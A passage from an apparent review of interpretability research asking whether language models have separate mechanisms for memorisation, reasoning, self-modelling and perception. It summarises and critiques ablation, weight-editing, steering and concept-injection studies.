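The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies the whole of A. The eigenvectors of A, written v, are patterns of input, and their eigenvalues μ measure how strongly each pattern occurs. The eigenvectors of G, written u, are patterns of output, and their eigenvalues λ measure how sensitive the loss is to each. The weight matrix W is then a sum of components, each of which reads one input pattern and writes one output pattern:

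W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ, the product of its output and input eigenvalues. To edit the model, Merullo and colleagues kept components in order of curvature, starting with the highest, until they accounted for 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest. For example, if the output eigenvalues were 5 and 1 and the input eigenvalues were 8 and 2, the four components would have curvatures of 40, 10, 8 and 2. The first accounts for 40 of the total 60, or 67 percent, so the edit would keep it and delete the other three.

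They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 32 layers. This serves the same purpose as an ablation, but it changes the model's weights, whereas most ablations change only activations. They didn't need examples of memorised text to rank the components, but they did use some to choose the layers.

### What the edit removed

Given the first 64 tokens of a memorised training passage, the model exactly reproduced the next 48 tokens 99.9 percent of the time before the edit and 3.4 percent of the time afterwards. On a separate set of famous quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. The edited model could no longer recite the line after "Double, double toil and trouble" but could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution. Its predictions of ordinary text worsened only moderately, with perplexity (roughly the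 number of equally likely next tokens) rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

These are the effects on some of the other tests, as scores out of 100:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Questions about people and things (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| School maths problems in words (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
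| Sums with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Expressions such as "not (True) and False" | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
| Working out the order of three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108% |

The edit harmed the model's performance on factual questions more when the model had to recall the facts than when it could read them in the prompt. It hardly affected logic, but it harmed arithmetic at least as much as factual recall. The edit therefore groups arithmetic with memory and separates it from logic, whereas psychologists would call both arithmetic and logic reasoning, so it doesn't divide the model's abilities into memory and reasoning in the human sense.

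In one school maths problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. Its only mistake was in the final step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

This is the reverse of Kean and Boix-Adsera's result, in which judgements about conditional arguments got worse and multiplication was largely unaffected. Together, the two results suggest a double dissociation between logic and arithmetic, though they come from different models and different tests. On the test most like Kean and Boix-Adsera's, judging whether an argument is valid, OLMo's score fell from 54 to 52. Guessing would score about 50, so OLMo had too little ability before the edit for this test to show whether the edit damaged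 it. Better evidence comes from puzzles about who is lying, on which OLMo scored 82.4 before the edit and 82.8 after it.

### Why did arithmetic get worse?

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise directions that it seldom uses for anything else. Average curvature can't distinguish these explanations. If one token in 1,000 involves addition, a direction used in every addition but little else will have an average curvature about a thousandth of its curvature during addition. It would look flat even if it carried out a completely general procedure, as Llama's addition neurons may. The ranking measures how widely the model uses a direction, which is only an indirect sign of whether the direction stores particular answers.

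The results for facts fit this reading. Recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while recall of companies' chief executives fell 78 percent from its original level. Estimating curvature on text full of sums would test the explanation for arithmetic. If the edit then spared arithmetic but still suppressed recitation, the directions it had removed before were probably used for calculating rather than recalling memorised sums.

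An existing method, BalancedSubnet, also partly separates recitation from arithmetic. It uses labelled examples of memorised text to learn which MLP parameters to switch off. In Merullo and colleagues' comparison, it cut exact recitation of memorised passages to 6.0 percent, while the score on school maths fell from 67.5 to 61.0. It was less thorough, however, as the model still recited 60 percent of the quotations.

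### Memorised labels in vision models

Researchers can control what an image classifier memorises more strictly than they can for a language model. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on a large set of photographs, giving 10 percent of them random labels. The model could learn those labels only by memorising them. The team then edited the MLP blocks of its first and last layers:

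| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the memorised random label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Gives the true label for those photographs | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Correct on new photographs | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The edited model recognised two thirds of the photographs it had learned to mislabel, so it must have kept a general ability to recognise them, which the memorised labels had overridden. In this case, memorisation and generalisation are clearly separate.

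Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found similar effects in a smaller image classifier, using exact curvature for each layer instead of the K-FAC estimate. They added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to the training set. When they kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on real pictures but below 30 percent on the memorised noise. In the last layer, no number of directions kept accuracy high on real pictures and low on the noise.

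When they instead gave some real pictures wrong labels, the separation in a late layer was clearer if they computed curvature only on correctly labelled pictures. The data used to compute curvature therefore affects which directions count as flat. This supports the suspicion that arithmetic looked like memorisation partly because ordinary text contains few sums.

### Memory for the context

The K-FAC edit harmed recall from the weights much more than reading from the prompt, so the two kinds of memory seem to depend on partly different components. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) produced the opposite pattern in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They hid a statement in a long text and asked a question whose answer depended on the statement's meaning, so that copying a matching phrase wouldn't help. They then scored every attention head by how far its output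 pushed the model towards the right answer, comparing what the head drew from the hidden statement with what it drew from the rest of the text.

Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Without the highest-scoring heads, the model could still name the country a city belongs to, answer popular factual questions and do two-number sums about as well as before. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related effect on recalling lists in order. In a Llama model, the probability of following one recalled item with the next in the list was 0.28 after ablating 50 heads that copy earlier sequences, compared with 0.90 after ablating random heads.

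Taken with the K-FAC edit, these results resemble the impairments of patients H.M. and K.F. One intervention impairs long-term knowledge more than use of the context, and the other does the reverse. The interventions were on different models, OLMo and Qwen, just as the impairments were in different patients. Gema and colleagues also used easy factual questions about well-known things, and Merullo and colleagues found that common facts are the hardest to disrupt, so harder questions might have revealed some damage. Still, it would be surprising if a transformer showed no such separation, because only attention heads can carry information from one token to another.

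But individual heads may not have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of what models do when the prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. Heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured stored knowledge could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

Memory for the context is also hard to separate from reasoning. The same ablation in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on stories where the model has to track an object from place to place. These drops don't show that the heads combine the facts, because a model that can't retrieve facts can't combine them either. Arithmetic survived the ablation, which suggests that the heads aren't needed for every kind of reasoning.

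### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the residual stream instead of a set of parts. They asked GPT-4o to rate exam questions from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning. They then took the activations at the last token of each question and computed

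r = average on reasoning questions − average on recall questions

A question's position along r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating in Llama-3-8B. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, lay near the middle. To test whether the direction affects answers, Hong and colleagues changed each activation *h* to h + αr, with α positive for reasoning tests and negative for recall tests. Scores rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test, by 0.8 to 15.5 points. For example, Llama's score rose from 49.0 to 53.1 on school maths and from 33.4 to 35.6 on PopQA.

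The team tuned α on separate questions, so even a direction with no special meaning might give small gains. Random directions tuned the same way would be a useful comparison. Steering also raised accuracy from zero to 21 percent on 184 questions that the model had got wrong and whose position along r disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. This result is weaker than it looks, because accuracy on questions chosen for their wrong answers can only go up. Most questions in this exam have ten options, so switching to a different option at random would be right about 11 percent of the time.

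Even a direction that reliably controls the balance between recall and reasoning is weaker evidence than finding separate mechanisms. Suppose r represents whether a question needs working out, and a higher value makes the model write more steps before it answers. Increasing α would then help with maths, and decreasing it would help with quick factual answers, even if the same neurons and heads handled both. The method also always places recall and reasoning at opposite ends of one line, because r is the difference between their averages, so it can't show that the two vary independently.

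The direction helps to show that models can solve similar problems in different ways. Hong and colleagues compared the GSM8K school maths problems with a version that changes the numbers and other details. Pushing activations along it towards recall lowered scores more on the altered problems than on the originals. A slight push improved scores on the originals, which suggests that the models had partly memorised them.

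### Trying to remove each ability

A double dissociation would be better evidence of separate machinery. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for one and reported these changes in accuracy:

| Ablated parts | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

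The design is sound because it includes a random control and the scores cross over. But the test had only 30 questions for each ability, so a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the paper leaves Llama and Mistral to future work.

The tasks also differed in many ways besides whether they needed reasoning. A typical recall question was "What is the capital of France?", while some reasoning tasks asked the model to translate into Chickasaw, a Native American language, from a few example sentences. Many units would respond differently to such prompts whatever their function, and Fartale and colleagues classed 74 percent of attention heads and about a third of MLP neurons as specialised. Other reasoning questions were easy to answer from memory, such as which continent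 Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe.

Fartale and colleagues found that the layers consistently specialised for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and that those specialised for recall included most of layers 3 to 17, as well as 19 and 25. This doesn't fit their conclusion that early layers support recall and later layers support reasoning.

### Profiles along a continuum

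In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust such differences between layers. They treat recall and reasoning as ends of a continuum, defined by how much a model must transform information to reach an answer. They measured activity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Fartale and colleagues had used, at the last token of questions from 24 benchmarks. In the early layers, the share of activations close to zero varied between benchmarks.

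Then they added "Answer:" to the end of every question. The differences shrank, and the new ranking of the benchmarks correlated at only 0.37 with the old one. Knowledge tests and reasoning tests didn't differ significantly on this measure, with or without the added ending. Much of the original pattern had come from how the questions ended. Fartale and colleagues also recorded activity at the last token, so their layer differences could have the same cause.

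Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct multiple-choice option from a model's activations before the model had written anything. Averaged over three models, the classifiers did better on two tests of knowledge than on two tests of reasoning, and this remained true when the researchers swapped the prompt templates. A model may be able to retrieve a fact while it processes the question, but need to write intermediate steps before it can solve a problem. However, the results also varied between the two knowledge tests. In Qwen, the classifier beat always guessing the most common answer by 0.69 on one knowledge test but by only 0.22 on the other, close to the 0.18 on one of the reasoning tests.

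In Wang and colleagues' scores for 16 models, knowledge rises more consistently with size than reasoning does within the same model family. Asking a model to think step by step raised the average reasoning score in 14 of the models and the knowledge score in 9. Wang and colleagues did not ablate any part of the models, and they make no causal claim. The scores are useful for describing models, but a single mechanism could produce different patterns for knowledge and reasoning if some tasks needed it to run for more steps.

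### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that this also helps models recall simple facts, which might seem to need no reasoning. In models that let users switch reasoning on or off, the same model gave correct answers to simple questions with reasoning on that it almost never gave with reasoning off.

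Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning. Most of the rest comes from recalling related facts. With reasoning switched off, giving the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning recovered most of the improvement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning mainly helps models reach facts they have stored but can't produce directly.

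It can be hard to say whether such an answer is recalled or inferred. A model might conclude that Oasis played early gigs at the Boardwalk because it remembers that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. By default, models don't seem to make the best use of reasoning to help them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts but not their maths, and that further training improved recall.

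Elhelo and colleagues' ablations suggest that reasoning helps partly by letting a model use several stored versions of a fact. After they removed the parts of Gemma-2-9B behind a fact in one question format, accuracy in that format fell by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. When they instead removed the parts for another format, accuracy fell by at most 8 percent for direct answers and by 11 to 31 percent with reasoning.

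Developers can train a model to label its steps as memory or reasoning. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with special tokens, which improved performance and made errors easier to trace. Training imposed this division on the text, but the same parts of the model could still produce both kinds of step.

Long reasoning also relies on memory of the context. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count items scattered through a long text by listing them one at a time. Ablating the heads that find the next item raised the failure rate for that step by 60 percentage points in a Qwen model and 80 in a Gemma model. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 10 and 6.7 points. The effect on the final count was less specific. Failures rose by 100 points in both models, but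 ablating random heads also raised them by 36.7 and 56.7 points.

Reasoning can in turn interfere with this memory. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested how well models retrieved information from the prompt before and after solving maths problems. The models stayed accurate at maths but became much worse at retrieval. They often failed to copy the right value even when the researchers supplied the correct key and the exact words just before the value. This resembles the failure Gong found on the N-back task, where models attended to the right item but still gave the wrong answer.

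## Do models have a separate mechanism for modelling themselves?

A model can contain information that never reaches its answer, so its answers about itself may not reflect what it contains. A model that writes "I'm not sure about that date" may have a part that tracks how reliable its information about the date is, or it may write this only because people often write it.

"Self-model" covers at least four abilities:

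| Ability | Example | What the answer has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting internal states | Saying whether an unexpected concept is active | The model's activations at that moment |
| Knowing what one knows | Saying whether it can name a town's mayor | Whether it gets the name right |
| Describing one's dispositions | Saying whether it prefers risky bets | What it chooses when offered a bet |
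| Keeping up a character | Answering as a helpful assistant all through a conversation | The character its developers trained |

If a single mechanism served all four abilities, ablating it should impair each of them more than ablating random parts of the model does. It should not impair arithmetic or the ability to answer questions about what other people think. If it impaired the latter, the mechanism might serve questions about minds in general. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on all four abilities, but researchers have run weaker tests of whether skill at one kind of self-report carries over to another.

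The results mostly count against a single mechanism. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked ten models to predict a word they were about to write, or which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning about it. In other tasks, models had to work out which prompt had led to a response. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, but those that scored high on one task didn't reliably score high on another. Scores for predicting a word and predicting a decision correlate at about 0.56 across the ten models, and at only about 0.26 without the weakest one, though neither figure is precise with so few models.

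Training models to predict their own behaviour doesn't carry over well to related tasks either. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues found that this training didn't make models better at tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Models' knowledge of their own grammar may be different again. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald compared 21 open models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences themselves, and concluded that the answers showed no introspection.

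### Injecting a concept

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check without knowing what the state is, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created the state. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. While the model answered, he added the vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to its residual stream, much as Hong and colleagues steered models between recall and reasoning. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't tell from it whether one occurred.

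Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to notice something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

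Lindsey counts a model's report of its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate, depends causally on that state, and isn't inferred from the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. A model could fail this last requirement and still answer correctly. If a researcher injects the concept "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the injection makes that word likely. Asking whether it notices anything unexpected makes this shortcut harder, but Lindsey acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that models meet the last requirement. He doesn't claim to have found a general introspective mechanism, and writes that the mechanisms "could still be rather shallow and narrowly specialized".

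Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models have several mechanisms for modelling themselves. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if he had also injected "bread" into its activations before that reply. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts. Lindsey also cites circuits that other researchers have found for distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ablating those circuits during an injection experiment would test whether models use any of the same parts to track what they know and to report their internal states.

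### Which parts detect, and which parts name

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible for detecting injected concepts in Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The most important component was the MLP block of layer 45. Replacing its output with its average output from runs without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.0 to 24.2 percent.

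The team looked inside such blocks using transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break a block's activity into more interpretable features. They found two groups of features that act in sequence. "Evidence carriers", in earlier layers, respond to injections in particular directions and suppress "gate" features, which promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes little. Ablating all the carriers that feed the main gate roughly doubled the gate's activity during an injection. So the model answers "No" by default, and detects an injection when enough carriers act together to suppress that answer.

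Naming the concept depends on largely different parts in later layers. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer for it, with words claiming that it had detected a thought, and let it fill in the concept. These are the effects of ablating the gates:

| | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the injection | 39.5% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Names the concept when forced to | 57.7% | 46.2% | 20% |

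This is only a single dissociation, and detection may just be more fragile than identification. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found nearly the reverse. When they stopped injecting once Qwen3-235B began to answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in its later half. They used a different model and changed the injection instead of ablating anything, so this isn't a full double dissociation, but it makes it less likely that detection is just more fragile.

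In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters could tell where a concept had been injected, rather than which concept it was. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a prompt, or at none, and the model had to answer with the position's label or "none". The models named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials, where random guessing among the positions would get 10 percent. However, they gave false positives much more often than Opus 4.1, naming a position in 11 to 37 percent of trials without an injection. The researchers had also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

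In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads and router heads. To test this division, they gave the gate heads their activity from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads their activity from a run with an injection at another. The models named the injection position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the one from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5 percent. When the gate heads were given activity from a run without an injection, the models often answered "none", even though the router heads still had activity from a run with one. They say the roles partly overlap, since both groups affect how often the model reports a position.

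The two studies' findings seem to conflict over which components matter. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head was critical and that ablating a whole attention layer made little difference, whereas Zou and colleagues traced the report to heads. The task may partly explain this, because naming a position requires carrying information from that position to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. Heads may also compensate for one another. Zou and colleagues chose their 32 heads as a group, from several layers, so their search could find heads that matter only in combination.

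Neither study's main experiments show whether ablation leaves the model's ordinary abilities intact. Both ablations reset parts of the model to the values they have when nothing is injected, so they would change nothing when the model does a sum or answers an ordinary question. To find out whether the gates are specific to self-reports, researchers would have to set them to an average or to zero while the model does other tasks. Questions whose correct answer is "no" would be the most informative, because many gate features also respond to text in which somebody answers a question negatively.

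### Noticing that something is wrong

Detecting an injection may require very little knowledge of what it contains. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the model could partly identify the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it. Wrong guesses also came earlier in the response than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model detects an anomaly and then guesses what it was, and that continued injection sometimes pushes it towards the right word.

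Lederman and Mahowald's controls show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, an injection made Qwen claim that a different model had received an injected thought as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent. It reported genuine injections at a higher rate at those settings, and Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that models can introspect, in a sense that doesn't require access to content.

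Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting injections at all. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state. To separate the injection from the unusual state, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these concepts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated text. Llama tended to report an injection and Qwen tended to report nothing.

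Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate detection wouldn't be enough. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some total exceeded a threshold. Its output would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the program wouldn't represent that state as its own. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's ordinary processing and that researchers can dissociate from it.

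Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change can itself be introspective, if the report depends on the change and isn't just a direct translation of it. They also found that the models couldn't locate a concept when its word simply appeared in the text at one of the ten positions. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, though one extra word in a list is much less unusual than an instruction to be obsessed with something. Whether the detector is a separate mechanism for self-modelling depends on what else it does. If it also helps the model notice a strange sentence in a story, it is a general anomaly detector and not part of a self-model. Ablating it while the model looks for sentences that don't belong would test this.

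Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues altered one of nine sentences in this way and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Random guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
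|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was therefore present and easy to read, but the model couldn't report it. The probe reached 37.2 percent even before any training, because attention carries traces of a large disturbance forward whatever the weights are. Training mostly added the ability to turn the trace into an answer. That ability was narrow, since the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

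### Dispositions and the assistant character

Reports about preferences seem to work differently, because they can draw on the same parts that produce the choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data included the choices but not the weight each character gave to each feature. Partway through training, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By a later checkpoint, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report the weights.

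The researchers then trained small add-ons to the model for new characters. This produced 32 versions that reported their character's preferences accurately and 32 that did not, though both groups chose about equally well. For each version, the researchers scored how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate versions and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The accurate versions relied most on layer 38 for both tasks, while the inaccurate ones relied most on layer 38 for reporting and layer 49 for choosing. This suggests that the model reports a preference well when the preference is stored early enough for its existing question-answering machinery to use it. A separate self-model with its own copy of the preferences would not need that overlap. However, the preferences belong to fictional characters, so the model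 may represent them as facts about somebody else.

The character that developers train into a model strongly affects whether it reports its states. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, claimed to detect injections about as often when there was none as when there was one. In OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Detection was most reliable when the model answered in its usual role as the assistant. When the prompt described a conversation between Alice and an AI called Bob, the model reported injections that hadn't happened.

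Assistants also learn to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the residual stream that leads Gemma to refuse requests. Its detection of injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, removed the same kind of direction from three smaller models, which then attributed more consciousness and agency to themselves. So one intervention affects both reports of internal states and the character's claims about itself. But the gates that detect injections still worked in Gemma without this direction. The link between the two abilities may therefore be a tendency to avoid talking about inner states rather than a shared model of the self.

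Further training can even change which pronoun a model favours. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Plisiecki and colleagues (2026) compared the probability of sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". A base model favoured "I", but after further training it favoured "you". First-person phrases were about six times as common as the alternatives in one large collection of pretraining text, but only about one and a half times as common in the later training data. The researchers don't treat the reversal as evidence against a self-model, and word frequencies could explain much of it.

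### Oneself and other people

Some philosophers hold that people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If that were true of models, they would need no separate mechanism for self-knowledge. Researchers could test this directly by finding the parts of a model that represent another agent's beliefs, ablating them, and checking whether the model also gets worse at reporting its own beliefs. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

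Research on how models represent other agents' beliefs suggests what to ablate. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B answers false-belief questions. Middle-layer attention heads track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and later heads retrieve the answer. The middle-layer heads also handle outdated photographs, so they aren't specific to minds, and a theory-of-mind localizer that subtracts photograph stories from belief stories would tend to miss them. Heads this general might also handle the model's own outdated information, but Sahin and colleagues leave open whether there are further mechanisms specific to beliefs.

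A 2024 study described in the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing self and other. Probes on two 7-billion-parameter models could separately decode what a character believed and what was true in the story. Steering a model along the directions the probes found changed its answers. The review treats this as a distinction between self and other, but any reader knows what is true in the story, and the model could represent that without representing it as its own belief.

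Kim and colleagues did compare self and other, but for a different ability. After they removed the refusal direction, the models attributed more of a mind to themselves, while their scores on three theory-of-mind tests didn't change significantly. A model's claims to be conscious can therefore change without much effect on its reasoning about other people's beliefs, but this result doesn't show how the model represents its own beliefs.

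The best behavioural comparison is Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which placed 28 models in a text game where characters leave a room while others move objects between containers. The model plays one of the characters and can tell a teammate what a container holds, ask a teammate, or do nothing. To play well, it has to track when a teammate's information is out of date and when its own is. The ten people who played did about equally well at both. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the most recent ones matched people at tracking others' knowledge, but none did much better than chance at tracking their own. Across models, self-knowledge scores did not correlate with scores on any other task.

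That would be surprising if models applied one procedure to every character, since the text describes "you" leaving the room just as it describes anyone else leaving. But models could still have a single procedure and fail to apply it to "you", or fail to act on the result. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were almost perfect at both versions of the game. Ablating the heads that Sahin and colleagues found while a model plays both versions would help to distinguish these explanations. The model would have to write out its reasoning, because otherwise it shows too little self-knowledge for the ablation to reduce.

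## Is perception separate from reasoning in models that see?

Developers build a division between perception and reasoning into vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 1,024 patches. A connector converts the lists into the form the language model uses for its text tokens. The language model then processes these visual tokens together with the question and writes the answer.

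A model without its encoder couldn't see but could still add numbers given as text, whereas nothing could answer without the language model, so the design guarantees only a single dissociation. The design also doesn't determine which part does the perceiving, because an encoder could pass on little more than patches of colour and leave the language model to work out that they form a dog. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that dividing a small artificial network into modules does not in general make the modules specialise. They specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when resources were scarce. It therefore remains an open question what happens to image information once it enters the language model.

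### The same question about a picture and a text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B the same questions in two formats, image and text. To count bananas, for example, a model was given either a picture of some objects or a list such as "car flower banana". The other tasks were to do sums, name the colour of an object in a given position, recall facts about a person or landmark, and identify the mood of a scene. The models usually did better with text.

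For each task and format, the researchers used attribution patching to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80 percent. They divided each circuit into the components that matter at the picture or list, at the question, and at the last token, where the answer begins. They then compared the two formats, correcting the overlap for chance:

adjusted IoU = (IoU − IoU of random circuits) / (1 − IoU of random circuits)

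They also swapped components between formats. For example, they ran a model on a picture with the picture circuit, but used the text circuit's components at the question. As with cross-task faithfulness, only the list of components came from the other format.

| Part of the prompt | Adjusted overlap | Faithfulness after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or list | About 0 | Falls to the level of random components |
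| Question | 12% | Changes little |
| Last token | 38% | Changes little |

Components found with text handle the question almost as well when the model has a picture, even though they overlap little with the components found with pictures. The small overlap is therefore weak evidence that models use mostly separate mechanisms for the two formats. Either the two sets do much the same job, or the few components they share account for most of the performance. Only the processing of the picture or list itself is clearly specific to the format. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar mismatch between overlap and function in copying circuits, where even repeated searches on the same data gave different results. It would help to know how much the components found by two searches on the same format overlap here.

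The language model also seems to keep interpreting the picture after the encoder finishes. Visual tokens grew more similar to the matching words as they passed through the layers, but the similarity peaked only after tokens further along in the input had drawn information from them. To test whether this delay reduces accuracy, Nikankin and colleagues took the visual tokens' activations from later layers and reran the model with them inserted into earlier layers. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about 32 percent of the gap between pictures and text.

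Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points on judging mood accounts for a good part of that average. If all 15 combinations of model and task count equally, the other 14 gained about 3.7 points on average. The researchers chose the best-performing layers from many candidates, which favours a positive result. But a similar procedure on text prompts gave smaller gains in about 79 percent of cases, so the extra processing seems to help with pictures in particular, which would mean that perception continues past the connector.

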